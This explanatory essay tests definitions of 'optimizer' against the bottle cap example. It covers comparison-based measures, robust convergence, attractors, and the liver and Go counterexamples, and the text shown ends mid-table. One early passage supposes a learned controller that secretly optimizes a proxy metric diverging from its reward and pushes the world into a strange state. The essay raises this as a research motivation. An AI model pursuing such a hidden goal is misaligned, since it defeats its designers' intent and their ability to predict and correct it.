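# Bottle caps and other passive constraints as tests for definitions of an optimizer

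## The bottle cap example and the terms it needs

In computer science, an optimization algorithm is a program that looks for the best or nearly best solution to a problem with a measurable score. Researchers who study agents use "optimizer" more broadly, for anything that steers part of the world toward some outcome, but they haven't agreed on a definition. The bottle cap example tests proposed definitions because a bottle cap secures an outcome very effectively, yet almost nobody wants to call it an optimizer.

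A lid screwed onto a bottle of water makes the water far more likely to stay in the bottle. Without the lid, or with one that was loose or had a hole in it, the water would probably leave sooner or later, by evaporating or because someone knocked the bottle over. So the lid has a large effect, always in the same direction, on something people care about. If an optimizer is anything that makes some outcome much more likely than it would otherwise have been, then the lid is optimizing for water staying in the bottle.

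That seems wrong. The lid is a rigid piece of plastic of the right shape. It can't detect where the water is or do anything but stay in place, even if the water leaks out through a crack. Abram Demski, who came up with the example, made roughly this point in *Selection vs Control* (2019), which says that a bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators and is "essentially inanimate", however well it does its job. A thermostat, the next item on Demski's list, has a sensor, an actuator and a rule for correcting the temperature when the reading is off.

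The Dovetail research group, which works on the definition problem, treats the cap as the canonical example of a very small change that drastically shrinks the range of things that can happen next but doesn't look like the addition of an optimizer. Its wiki page *Defining optimization* extends the intuition to the whole system by noting that a capped bottle sitting still doesn't look like an optimizing system either. This extension makes the example a test for definitions that apply only to whole systems as well.

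### Why Filan wanted a definition

Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, published the example on 31 August 2018 in the blog post "Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers". He credited Demski, who had come up with it in conversation.

Filan worried that people might write code that contains an optimizer without noticing. Suppose a programmer uses reinforcement learning, a method that selects a controller because it earns high reward in some environment. The controller here is a neural network that takes in an observation and returns an action. Without the programmer knowing, the controller might itself choose actions by how well they score on some metric. High scores on that metric have coincided with high reward so far, but this isn't guaranteed to continue. If it stops, a controller that optimizes for the metric could push the world into a strange state.

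Filan wanted to be able to tell from an algorithm's source code alone whether it is an optimizer. Much of the reason for having a definition is to avoid running systems that turn out to be optimizers, so the test can't depend on running the program. He therefore rejected the familiar definition of an optimizer as a system that people can't usefully predict mechanically but can predict by assuming that it does nearly as well as possible on some objective. Anyone who has the source code can compute the system's behavior mechanically, so this definition fails in the case Filan needed it to cover.

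A definition could classify lids correctly without being checkable from code. It might, for example, rely on watching what happens to the water over a month, which would be no use to the programmer. Looking back on the post, Filan wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had produced a definition that avoided the counterexamples and also corresponded to the mechanics of the system.

### Optimizers and the things they make

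A bottle cap is a product of optimization, because somebody designed it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use the bottle cap to distinguish two ideas that are easy to confuse when a system is called "optimized". A system's purpose is what some other process optimized it to do, and its goal is what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. They require an optimizer to carry out an internal search, so on their account a bottle cap has a purpose but no goal. The optimizer in this example is the human who searched through possible tools for one that would hold water in a bottle.

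We can know a thing's purpose without knowing whether it has a goal, or what that goal is. Training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier generally doesn't optimize anything itself. In Hubinger and colleagues' rough sketch, evolution selected the heuristics that plants follow, but plants aren't trying to achieve anything, though Demski disagrees about plants. Evolution also produced human brains, which do pursue goals, but those goals needn't match what evolution selected for. For example, some people decide not to have children.

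I think the distinction also explains why it is tempting to call the lid an optimizer. The snug fit between lid and bottle is evidence of optimization, but the designer did that optimizing before the lid existed. Someone who infers from the lid's effects that the lid is optimizing mistakenly attributes the designer's work to the lid.

But the fact that a bottle cap has a designer isn't enough to rule it out as an optimizer. Chess programs have designers too, and a chess program that searches through possible moves is about as clear a case of an optimizer as there is. Anyone who wants to exclude the cap still has to name something that the chess program has and the cap lacks.

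Hubinger and colleagues define a "behavioral objective" as the objective that a system's behavior appears to optimize, and they concede that arguably everything has one, including bricks and bottle caps. A bottle cap's could be a function that gives 1 if the cap does whatever it in fact does and 0 otherwise. The cap would get a perfect score in every situation, but the score would be uninformative. A definition of an optimizer therefore can't exclude the bottle cap simply by saying that it lacks an objective. If the definition required only that *some* objective fit the behavior, every object would qualify. It has to restrict which objectives count or include a criterion besides fit.

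### The terms, with the bottle as illustration

Much of the argument over the lid uses terms from the mathematics of systems that change over time. The *configuration space* is the set of all states the system can be in under the analyst's description. For the bottle, a natural choice is every possible arrangement of the water, inside or outside it. An analyst could also include the lid's position, or track only the water level.

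The *target set* contains the states that the system is supposedly optimizing for, which here are the arrangements with all the water in the bottle. It is a very small part of the configuration space because a room has far more places for water outside a bottle than in it.

The *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the system ends up in the target set. For a marble in a bowl, the target set is the bottom, and the basin is everywhere in the bowl from which the marble rolls down to it. For a capped bottle on a shelf, the basin includes the arrangements with all the water inside, because the water stays inside. An arrangement with a cupful on the floor is outside the basin, because nothing in the system will put that water back.

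A *perturbation* is an outside change to the system's state while it is running. For example, tipping the capped bottle on its side leaves the water within the target set, while drawing off some water with a syringe and squirting it onto the floor takes the system out of that set.

These two pushes show the difference between *retention* and *recovery*, the most important distinction for the lid. Let *T* be the target set, *B* the basin, and *x*(*t*) the state at time *t*. Retention means that if *x*(0) is in *T*, then *x*(*t*) stays in *T* at every later time. Mathematicians call such a set positively invariant. Recovery means that the system ends up in *T* from at least some states outside it. Retention therefore places all of *T* inside *B*, and recovery makes *B* larger than *T*.

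The lid supplies retention and no recovery. A heated room with a thermostat has both, since it stays near the set temperature and also gets back there after somebody has left a window open. (No physical object satisfies "every later time" strictly. A hammer puts an end to the lid's retention, so in practice retention and recovery both come in degrees.)

A *passive constraint* is an object that limits what can happen by its shape or rigidity, without sensing or responding. Lids, fences and tortoise shells are all passive constraints. The term only describes how these objects work. Whether any of them are optimizers depends on how "optimizer" is defined.

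Finally, the *baseline* is what would have happened if the object were absent or replaced by something random. With no lid the bottle is open, while a random lump of plastic resting on the neck would slow evaporation a little but do nothing when the bottle fell over. The choice of baseline is unclear for a lid, as it is for controllers in general. Demski points out in *Selection vs Control* that when an algorithm searches an explicit list of options, anyone can compare its pick with an option drawn at random. A controller acting in the world takes only one path, so it has to be compared with hypothetical alternatives, and it is much less clear which of them counts as un-optimized.

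### How a test case counts against a definition

A definition of "optimizer" gives a condition that all optimizers, and only optimizers, are supposed to meet. It can wrongly include something that isn't an optimizer (a *false inclusion*) or wrongly exclude something that is (a *false exclusion*). The lid is supposed to be a false inclusion. Filan later found a false exclusion for the same baseline definitions, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. In that example, a good Go player is choosing moves in order to win, while a Go master stands unnoticed behind the player, ready to take over and play better if the player falters or vanishes.

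Avoiding one of these errors risks the other, because a condition strict enough to exclude the bottle cap may also exclude things that belong. Demski made this complaint about requiring internal search. The requirement excludes bottle caps, but it also excludes plants, which he considered much more powerful optimizers.

How much a wrong verdict matters depends on what the definition is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes descriptive definitions, which are meant to fit existing usage, from explications, which keep a word's central uses and stipulate the rest. A descriptive definition is extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones either. Since bottle caps are real, a descriptive definition that wrongly counts them as optimizers is not even extensionally adequate.

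Odd results count less against an explication. Set theorists define the ordered pair of *x* and *y* as the set {{*x*}, {*x*, *y*}}. This makes *x* a member of a member of the pair, which is no part of the ordinary idea, but that is no objection because the definition does what mathematicians need. Filan, however, wanted a warning sign for code, and one that also applied to bottle caps would presumably apply to a great many harmless programs, so counting a bottle cap as an optimizer is a problem for that use. It would be less of a problem if the definition included a scale and placed bottle caps near the bottom. Demski thought it might be possible to invent a measure of "control power" that does this.

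A defender of the definition can therefore add a condition that excludes the lid, and then check what else it excludes, or accept that the lid is an optimizer, though a dull one. The philosopher Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, argues that the second kind of reply is sometimes correct. On his view, counterexamples count against a theory, but so do unacceptable theoretical consequences, needless complexity and concepts with no theoretical significance. If a theory does well on those other criteria, that can outweigh an intuition about a case. For example, people once took whales for fish and didn't count the sun as a star, but they dropped those judgments when they adopted better classifications.

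Weatherson adds that a counterexample does less damage to a theory if its defender can explain why the mistaken intuition is so natural. One explanation of the intuition about the lid is that people stop seeing agency in anything whose workings they fully understand. Filan didn't accept this, saying that he could understand a simple optimization algorithm down to the physics, and reproduce it at will, and it would still seem to him to be an optimization algorithm. That seems to me a good reply. If it is, being easy to understand is not alone what disqualifies the lid.

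Researchers sometimes accept counterintuitive results from a definition. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* discusses very simple systems that settle into some state. Most definitions would count these systems as optimizing, although they strike most people as unimpressive. The group is interested in the narrower class of agents, but says it tends to "bite this bullet" and count the simple systems as optimizing too, which it does not do for the bottle cap.

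The proposed definitions of an optimizer differ mainly in where they look:

- Definitions by comparison ask whether some outcome comes out much better than it would have at the baseline, and they are the ones Filan aimed the lid at.
- Definitions by robust convergence, such as Alex Flint's, look for a whole system that moves from a larger basin of attraction into a smaller target set despite perturbations.
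- Definitions by internal workings, such as the one Hubinger and his co-authors use, look inside the object for a process like search.
- Definitions by best prediction, in the spirit of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", count a system as an optimizer when treating it as pursuing a goal is the best way to predict it.
- Definitions by regulation, which come from cybernetics, ask whether the object keeps some important variable within limits when disturbances would otherwise drive it out.

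## Definitions that compare the world with and without the cap

You can test whether something makes a difference by removing it and seeing what changes. Applied to optimization, this suggests that optimizing means making an otherwise unlikely outcome happen. Filan's post describes a definition of this kind, in which a system optimizes an objective function (a score for how good an outcome is) to the extent that the function reaches much higher values than it would if the system didn't exist or did some other random thing.

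This test has several advantages. It doesn't depend on what is inside the object, so it works equally well for a person, a computer program or natural selection. It also allows for degrees, and it matches how people spot optimization in practice. Someone who finds a neat row of stones on a beach, sorted by size, concludes that a person put them there, because waves almost never arrange stones that way.

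### Yudkowsky's measure

The best-known version comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) turns the idea into a number. The calculation needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a baseline distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome when no optimization is going on. Take the outcome that actually happened, call it *x*, and add up the baseline probabilities of every outcome that ranks at least as high. The score is the base-2 logarithm of one over that sum:

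bits(*x*) = log₂ [1 / *P*(an outcome at least as good as *x*)]

For example, if there are eight equally likely outcomes and the second best one happens, the chance of doing at least that well was 2 in 8, so the score is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, since optimizers often produce results far less likely than one in a million. Shuffling a book's letters at random, for instance, would take vastly more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

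Yudkowsky also wanted the number to work as evidence of an optimizer. It measures how surprised someone should be by an outcome if they assumed there was no optimizer, so a high score is a reason to give up that assumption. A reader of the post objected that this looks like a familiar mistake about p-values, because the evidence also depends on how likely the outcome is with an optimizer. If any optimizer in the area were known to produce at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would be evidence *against* an optimizer, even though the chance of doing that well by luck is only 1 in 1,024.

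The other proposal Filan names, by Caspar Oesterheld, addresses a problem in ethics. Preference utilitarians want to satisfy the preferences of agents, but in a physical world an agent is an arrangement of matter, with no label giving its utility function (a numerical score for how much it prefers each outcome). Oesterheld's *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models* represents the world as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, and uses Bayes' theorem to infer the utility function of an agent inside it. The theorem compares how probable the object would be if it had a given utility function with how probable it is overall, so this proposal also depends on a comparison with what might have been there instead.

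### What the bottle cap scores

Suppose an uncapped bottle has a 20% chance of losing its water on any given day, and a capped bottle has a 0.1% chance. After 30 days, the chance that the water is still there is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.0012, without the cap and 0.999³⁰, or about 0.97, with it. Of the two possible outcomes, the bottle still holding its water ranks higher. With the uncapped bottle as the baseline, finding the water still in the capped bottle on day 30 scores log₂(1/0.0012), or about 9.7 bits.

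The score of 9.7 bits is for one result, the water staying in the bottle. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that reviews several optimization measures, scores an action by the average score of its possible results, weighted by probability. A capped bottle keeps its water with probability 0.97. Lost water scores 0 bits because every outcome is at least as good, so screwing the cap on scores 0.97 × 9.7, or about 9.4 bits.

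The score keeps growing even though the cap does not move. Each extra day adds about 0.32 bits, because an open bottle would be less likely to still hold its water. If a capped bottle still holds its water after a year, the outcome scores more than 117 bits.

We can also do the calculation molecule by molecule. A half-litre bottle takes up 1/100,000 of a 50 cubic metre room. If the baseline places each water molecule at random in the room, a molecule inside the bottle scores log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. Half a litre of water contains roughly 1.7 × 10²⁵ molecules. If their positions are independent, their scores add up to about 2.8 × 10²⁶ bits.

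These are wildly different scores for the same cap on the same bottle. The difference comes from the baseline:

| Baseline | Chance of being in the bottle | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bottle with its cap on, after 30 days | 0.97 | 0.04 bits |
| The bottle with no cap, after 30 days | 0.0012 | 9.7 bits |
| A molecule placed at random in the room | 0.00001 | 16.6 bits per molecule |

Yudkowsky's post can be read as using more than one of these baselines. It describes the simplest version as counting possible states, which leads to the molecule calculation, but it also calls the baseline the "unoptimized probabilities", which sounds more like a forecast for an open bottle. A wiki summary of the post, reprinted in *SEQ RERUN: Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), is closer to the forecast because it uses the improbability of the goals being met if the process were not present.

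Only the forecast gives any information about the cap. The molecule calculation doesn't include the cap, so an open bottle filled a minute ago gets the same 16.6 bits per molecule. That score measures how special the water's position is, not what put it there or keeps it there.

A defender of the measure could credit the bits to the cap's designer. Yudkowsky allows for this when he calls a Toyota Corolla an "optimized" object, because it is useful for getting things that people want. But we can't tell from the score alone when to credit a designer. The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did the work of writing it once, as Yudkowsky notes, while the program still had to work out its moves in every game. Both the cap and Deep Blue make an outcome much more likely than it would be without them, so both get a high score, although only Deep Blue has work left to do.

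The evidential reading has the same problem. Finding water in the bottle after 30 days is strong evidence that something has kept it there. But if the alternative to a cap is a robot that refills the bottle whenever the level drops, the water will be there about 97% of the time with the cap and perhaps 100% of the time with the robot. Finding water is therefore very weak evidence about which of the two was used.

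### The liver and the bank balance

Yudkowsky also has a condition that excludes the cap, because the cap is simpler to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer. Although excluding it this way made Filan uncomfortable, he accepted that the condition made the cap a less than compelling counterexample, and he looked for another that it wouldn't exclude.

He used his own liver as an example. A liver is a complicated system, so there is no short mechanical description to use instead. If it were missing, or behaved very differently, he would die and stop earning money, and his bank balance would be much lower. It even looks close to the best possible liver for raising his balance. As long as the rest of his body works as it does, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do differently that would make him much richer.

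On a with-and-without definition, Filan's liver optimizes his bank balance, and might do so very powerfully. If the chance of earning next year's salary without a liver were, say, one in a million, earning it would score about 20 bits, twice as much as keeping water in the bottle for a month. Filan thinks it is much better to say that the liver breaks down certain substances, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion, even though this describes its behavior less precisely.

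We can explain why a person's bank balance depends on their liver without supposing that the liver optimizes for money. Evolution produced the liver while selecting for organisms that reproduce a lot, which is somewhat related to having money. The liver also sort of optimizes parts of digestion, and a person can't earn anything without digesting food.

Readers of Filan's post tried to repair the definition. One pointed out that caps and livers are both products of optimizers, and suggested that if an objective is achieved much better because a system exists, the system is *downstream* of an optimizer for that objective. This gives the right answer for the cap, because its designer wanted water to stay in bottles.

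Filan agreed that the point was important but thought the new definition was still wrong. There would be far fewer Holiday Inns without the Earth's crust, so by that definition the crust would be downstream of an optimizer for the number of Holiday Inns. Similarly, his liver would be downstream of an optimizer for his income. The reader then added that the system must also be *causally* downstream of the optimizer. This excludes the crust, which existed before anyone wanted to build hotels. It is less clear that this excludes the liver, because someone who drinks less to be fit for work is an optimizer for income, and this partly determines the condition of their liver.

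Another suggestion was to look at how the effect comes about. The liver affects the bank balance only by affecting health, so it is better to think of the liver as optimizing health. But it is hard to know where to stop. The liver affects health only through particular chemical changes, and if we keep tracing the effect back, the liver ends up optimizing for exactly the physical effects it has, which every object does perfectly.

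The suggestion therefore included a penalty for complicated goals, with complexity possibly measured relative to the describer's concepts. For most people, "health" is a simple idea and a list of the liver's chemical functions is not, so they would call the liver a health optimizer. A medical scientist would find the list simple enough and prefer it. The penalty rules out the bank balance as the liver's goal, but the choice of goal now depends mostly on the penalty and very little on the comparison with a missing liver.

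Filan thought an account of "natural subgoals" would help explain why it makes sense to say that a liver serves digestion but not income. He hoped this might lead to a more computational definition, because a subgoal is a computational idea. But such a definition would describe how the system works, which a comparison of outcomes doesn't show.

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint argues that there is in general no answer to which part of a system is doing the optimizing, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. Flint applies the word "optimizing" to whole systems that robustly converge on a target. A person trying to make money, together with the rest of the economy, is such a system because the person can get around a fairly wide range of obstacles. The system needs the person's liver, just as a car needs its fuel pump to move, but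 that need doesn't make the pump the car's true "engine of locomotion".

Filan replied that a liver is clearly an optimizer, because it performs various tasks fairly reliably and helps keep conditions in the body stable. He had been asking whether it optimizes for income, and he answered that it doesn't.

This reply seems right. We may not be able to say which part of a car does the locomotion, but we can say that the fuel pump moves fuel and doesn't steer. Similarly, we can ask what a liver optimizes for even if nobody can divide the whole person neatly into a part that optimizes and a part that gets optimized. Filan also had a practical reason to want answers about parts. A programmer who learns only that the whole system is optimizing something still doesn't know whether to worry about the controller inside it.

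### The Go player with a stronger substitute

Removing the cap or the liver makes the outcome worse, although neither is optimizing for it. In 2024 Filan noticed that an object can also optimize for an outcome that would be no worse without it. His Go example, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, borrows its structure from a thought experiment about moral responsibility. Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist had put a chip in her brain that would have made her shoot him if she had decided not to. She couldn't have avoided shooting Bob, but she still seems responsible, because the chip never did anything.

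In the Go version, Filan is the player and the champion Shin Jinseo is the unnoticed master ready to take over. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so a with-and-without definition implies that he isn't optimizing to win, and might even imply that he is optimizing to lose.

To illustrate the size of the error, suppose Filan would win this game 60% of the time and Shin 99% of the time. If Filan were absent, Shin would play instead and the chance of a win would be 0.99, so a win by Filan scores log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.01 bits. If Shin goes home, the same moves by Filan, chosen by the same reasoning, could score several bits.

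Similarly, if a foil seal under the bottle cap holds water just as well as the cap does, removing the cap no longer makes a difference, so its score falls to almost nothing even though the cap hasn't changed. In both cases, the comparison measures how much worse the outcome would be without the object, which depends on whether a replacement is available.

One reader objected that if Filan's goal in the Go example were for his side to win, then not letting Shin play would be a failure to optimize for it. Perhaps Filan has a different goal, such as winning by himself or having fun. Assuming a different goal does rescue the definition in some cases. Filan can't win by himself if he isn't there, so he counts as strongly optimizing for that goal.

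The reader saw two difficulties with this. First, if we can always choose another goal, then anything a person does counts as optimizing very hard for doing exactly that. The remedy, again, is to allow only simple goals. Second, people make mistakes, and Filan doesn't know that Shin is there. The reader gave the example of a woman who has spent her life in a room with a button. People outside have given her every possible proof that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, and she likes paintings, so she presses it often. The button actually destroys paintings, so if we judge by results, she is trying to destroy them.

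To get this right, we would have to average what her behavior would achieve over all the situations she might be in, given what she has seen. But that average needs probabilities. We can choose them ourselves, in which case anyone with different beliefs will look foolish, or we can try to find out what she believes. So I think the reply fails to save the simple definition. A player who wants his side to win and doesn't know that Shin is standing there is optimizing for a win, and we know this because we know how he chooses his moves.

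### Which baseline?

People had been asking about the baseline for years before the Shin Jinseo example came up. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) quotes a description of a one-in-a-million solution as one that would take a million random tries to match, and asks what counts as a random try. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* offers several possible baselines: what we expect if we don't act, what we expect if we take some standard action, or what we expected before acting.

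Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued at length about whether any such default is acceptable. Garrett Baker thought it strange for optimization to depend on somebody's expectations. He argued that people who write an optimization algorithm know where it will end up, so the result doesn't surprise them, but it is still an optimization algorithm. Another commenter answered that the measure concerns how surprising the result would be *if* there were no optimizer, which someone who knows about the algorithm can still ask.

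Another complaint was that the score ignores how hard the outcome was to bring about. If one button produces the best possible world and another produces a taco, pressing the first scores vastly more bits, even though both are equally easy to press. We could try to fix this with a more realistic baseline, on which getting a taco is likely in Berkeley and unlikely in a desert. But the commenter worried that finding the right baseline would be more or less the entire problem, because we would already need to know what makes some things harder to achieve than others.

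The clearest defence of the baseline used the example of a robot that tidies a room. Suppose the owner thinks the room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies it, the result scores 11 bits, even if the owner was certain what the robot would do. Someone who objects to reasoning about imaginary worlds can run an experiment instead, making the same mess twice and recording what happens with the robot there and then without it.

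Comparing the world with and without the object is a good answer to the complaint that the score exists only in someone's head, but the bottle cap also scores well. If we fill 2,000 bottles, cap half of them and check them after 30 days, then on the illustrative figures about 970 of the capped bottles and about one of the uncapped bottles will still hold their water. The robot scores 11 bits and the cap 9.7, which is too small a difference to base a definition on.

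### What the impossibility result says

A better formula than Yudkowsky's might sort these cases correctly. In August 2023 a follow-up post, *Optimisation Measures: Desiderata, Impossibility, Proposals*, set out conditions that a good formula should satisfy. It considers measures that take a default distribution *p* over a finite set of outcomes, the distribution *q* that results from an action, and a utility function *u*.

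1. *Continuity*: the score varies continuously with *p*, *q* and *u*.
2. *Invariance under positive scaling*: multiplying *u* by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. *Invariance under translation*: adding a constant to *u* leaves the score unchanged.
4. *Zero for unchanged expected utility*: if *q* and *p* have the same expected utility, the score is 0.
5. *Strict monotonicity*: an action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
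6. *Convex-linearity*: the score of a probabilistic mixture of two distributions is the same mixture of their scores.
7. *Interesting and not weird*: the measure should offer insights that are hard to get from utility functions directly, and shouldn't behave absurdly.

Conditions 2 and 3 are there because utility functions that differ only in their units and zero point represent the same preferences. Condition 6 makes the score an average over individual outcomes.

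By the theorem, a measure meets conditions 1 to 6 if and only if it can be defined as follows. Each combination of a default and a set of preferences has one assigned utility function, which represents those preferences and gives the default an expected utility of 0. The assignment is continuous, and an action's score is its expected utility under the assigned function.

The first six conditions are compatible with one another. The impossibility comes from condition 7, which is informal. A measure that meets the other six is just expected utility with a particular choice of units, which isn't very interesting. The post treats this as moderately strong evidence that nothing can meet all seven, but leaves open the possibility that some clever choice of units would be interesting.

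The result has a more direct consequence for the bottle cap, and it follows from conditions 4 and 5 alone. Let the default be the uncapped bottle, and let *u* be 1 if the water stays in and 0 if it doesn't. The default scores 0 by condition 4. Capping the bottle raises expected utility from 0.0012 to 0.97, so every measure that also meets condition 5 must give the cap a positive score. By the same argument, every measure that meets both conditions gives the Go player a negative score when the default is that Shin plays. Changing the formula can't reverse either sign while those conditions and defaults stay in place.

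Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over outcomes, fails conditions 1, 4 and 5. For instance, an uncapped bottle compared with itself should score 0, but it averages about 0.01 bits because it very occasionally keeps its water and scores 9.7 bits. The measure also ignores how *much* better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to include this by using the share of the default's expected utility, counted upwards from the worst possible outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But the score then depends on outcomes that never happen. With only "water in" at 1 and "water gone" at 0, the capped result scores 0 bits. Adding an imaginary disaster with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of occurring raises the score to about 9.7 bits.

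The most promising new proposal in *Optimisation Measures* comes from the researcher Scott Garrabrant and drops condition 6. It first measures how far an action disturbs the default distribution, whether for better or worse. The post uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved an expected utility at least as high as the action did. An action that causes a large disturbance for a small gain therefore scores low, because a much smaller disturbance would have been enough. If expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would undo the loss.

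This definition meets the first five conditions and is a better measure of useful effect. It gives the cap about 9.2 bits. Screwing on a cap wastes very little, so penalizing waste hardly changes the cap's score.

Alex Altair had tried changing the baseline instead in *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), which treats optimization as the movement of a system's state up an ordering. Some systems move up or down by default, so Altair takes a set of starting states, lets each one run for the same length of time, and works out how far they move on average. The "counterfactual optimization" of a particular run is its distance from that average. Altair says that measures like this let us talk much more precisely about things like bottle caps as optimizers.

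These definitions make the comparison more precise, but someone still has to choose the starting states. A full, capped bottle doesn't move up or down the ordering. If most of the bottles in the set of starting states are open, the average bottle moves down as its water escapes, so the capped one scores well by comparison. If they are all full and capped, the average hardly moves and the cap's score is close to zero.

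A reader of Altair's draft was surprised to see bottle caps come up at this point, because the reader thought a cap fails to be an optimizer for a reason to do with robustness, namely that it stops keeping the water in when its environment changes. The draft treats robustness as a separate question about how much of the starting state can change before the impressive result disappears. Testing for it means leaving the cap on and changing other things, for example by cracking the bottle or moving some of the water outside, then seeing where the water ends up.

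## Definitions by robust convergence to a target set

If someone spills a cupful of water from a bottle and then screws the cap on, the spilled water stays on the floor. This is what matters under Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization*, which depends on whether a system reaches its target from a state outside it, regardless of how unlikely the target was.

On this definition, an optimizing system tends to evolve toward a target set from any state in a larger basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. Flint applies this to whole systems, so the system to test is the bottle, cap and water together rather than the cap alone.

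With *x*(*t*), *T* and *B* standing for the state, the target set and the basin as before, the conditions are:

1. If *x*(0) is in *T*, then *x*(*t*) is in *T* at every later time.
2. If *x*(0) is in *B*, then *x*(*t*) ends up in *T*.
3. Every state in *T* is also in *B*, and *B* contains some states that are not in *T*.

Flint usually strengthens condition 3 by requiring *T* to be small compared with *B*. The perturbation condition means that if an outside push moves the system from one state in *B* to another, the system still ends up in *T*.

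Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of 2 by searching for the *x* that minimizes (*x*² − 2)². It starts with an estimate of 1 and works out the slope of the function there, which is 4*x*(*x*² − 2), or −4. It then subtracts 0.001 times the slope from the estimate, which gives 1.004, and repeats. After a thousand or so steps, the estimate settles at 1.41421356.

Suppose somebody uses a debugger to change the estimate to 5 while the program is running. The slope at 5 is 460, so the next estimate is 4.54, the one after that is about 4.20, and the program continues down to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if somebody overwrote a variable they were using.

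Flint says that the first estimate can be any number, which isn't quite true with this step size. From 30, the program overshoots to about −78 and then to about 1,800, and the estimates keep growing until the program fails. From −3, it finds the negative square root. But the definition doesn't need an unlimited basin. Flint says elsewhere in the essay that every basin has a rim, and that an optimizing system "dies" when something pushes it over the rim.

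### Why the capped bottle fails

For the bottle, Flint takes the configuration space to be every possible arrangement of the water molecules, inside or outside. The target set *T* is the arrangements with all the molecules inside. The basin *B* contains only the arrangements in which all the molecules are already inside, because no others lead to the target set. So *B* equals *T*, condition 3 fails, and the capped bottle is not an optimizing system.

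Flint compares the bottle cap to a rock on a beach. Chemical bonds hold the rock's molecules together, so it tends to stay a rock. But the molecules don't tend to form a rock from a wide range of other arrangements, and if somebody chips a piece off, the piece doesn't rejoin the rock. If staying in the target set were enough to count as optimization, almost every solid object would be optimizing for staying in one piece.

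Flint also excludes the bottle because it isn't robust to perturbations. If we move a single water molecule outside, the molecule has no tendency to go back in. Flint says this is really the same reason as the earlier one, although it looks separate.

A system's basin *B* is larger than its target *T* exactly when the system can recover from at least one push out of the target. We saw when defining the terms that recovery makes *B* larger than *T*. Conversely, if *B* is larger than *T*, then it contains some state outside *T*, and the system can recover from a push that takes it to that state.

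No real cap meets condition 1 forever, and neither does anything on Flint's list of optimizing systems. If we sealed any of them in a chamber for long enough, its power source would run down and the contents would decay into a uniform gas. Flint suggests either assuming an outside power source or judging the system only up to some chosen time. A limit of 30 days is enough for the bottle. Dovetail's wiki page *Defining optimization* likewise concludes that optimization can be a temporary property of a system's path, since the states of many physical systems eventually spread out over everything possible.

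### Invariant sets and attractors

Mathematicians distinguished retention from convergence long before anyone applied the distinction to bottle caps. In *Some Metric Properties of Attractors with Applications to Computer Simulations*, McGehee (1988) requires more of an attractor than positive invariance, which means only that a system in the set stays there. An attractor must also have a *neighborhood*, a region that contains the set with some margin on every side, and the system must converge on the set from everywhere in that region.

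An invariant set is an attractor only if nearby states outside it also move toward it. As long as a bottle's cap holds, the arrangements with all the water inside are an invariant set. But they are not an attractor, because a water molecule just outside the glass has no tendency to go in.

The lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* define an attracting set by three conditions. The dynamics must map the set onto itself, states that start close to the set must stay close to it, and states in some neighborhood of the set must converge on it. None of these conditions follows from the other two. For example, the notes describe a rule that moves points around a circle, always in the same direction, and takes every point to 0 in the end. A point that starts just past 0 has to go nearly all the way around first, so points converge on 0 but don't all stay close to it when they start nearby.

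A system can stay close to a set without converging on it. A nudged satellite, for example, moves into a slightly different orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one. Flint correctly uses this as an example of a system that isn't optimizing, but a later passage of *The ground of optimization* lists a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a kind of attractor in which nearby paths converge on a repeating loop. Paths near a satellite's orbit don't converge on it. Unlike the satellite, the capped bottle doesn't even stay close to its target set after a small change, because a molecule that starts just outside the bottle can drift across the room.

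The capped bottle does seem to satisfy John Milnor's 1985 definition of an attractor, though, because that definition doesn't require a neighborhood. It requires a positive chance that a randomly chosen state will converge on the set, and it requires every part of the set to be essential. If we scatter the water molecules around the room at random, there is a tiny but positive chance that they will all land in the bottle, and if they do, they will stay there. If they also wander everywhere inside the bottle, then no part of the set is superfluous.

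The set of all possible states can also be an attracting set under the definition in *Attraction and Repulsion*, because it leaves no states outside that would have to converge. Condition 3 excludes both cases because their basins are no larger than their targets, apart from states with zero probability of being chosen at random. So having an attractor isn't enough to make a system an optimizing system. Flint's definition excludes the cap because it requires the basin to be larger than the target.

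### A machine that refills the bottle

We can compare the cap with something that does recover. Suppose, as before, that an open bottle has a 20% chance of losing its water on any given day, and a capped bottle has a 0.1% chance. Now add a machine that checks the bottle once a day and, if it's empty, has a 50% chance of refilling it.

Let *p* be the chance that there is water in the bottle today, *l* the daily chance of losing it and *r* the daily chance of a refill. Tomorrow's chance is then

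*p*′ = (1 − *l*)*p* + *r*(1 − *p*).

With a machine, this settles at *r*/(*r* + *l*) wherever it starts. For the machine and an open bottle, that is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The chances of finding water in the bottle after 30 days are:

| Set-up | Starting full | Starting empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cap and no machine | 0.001 | 0 |
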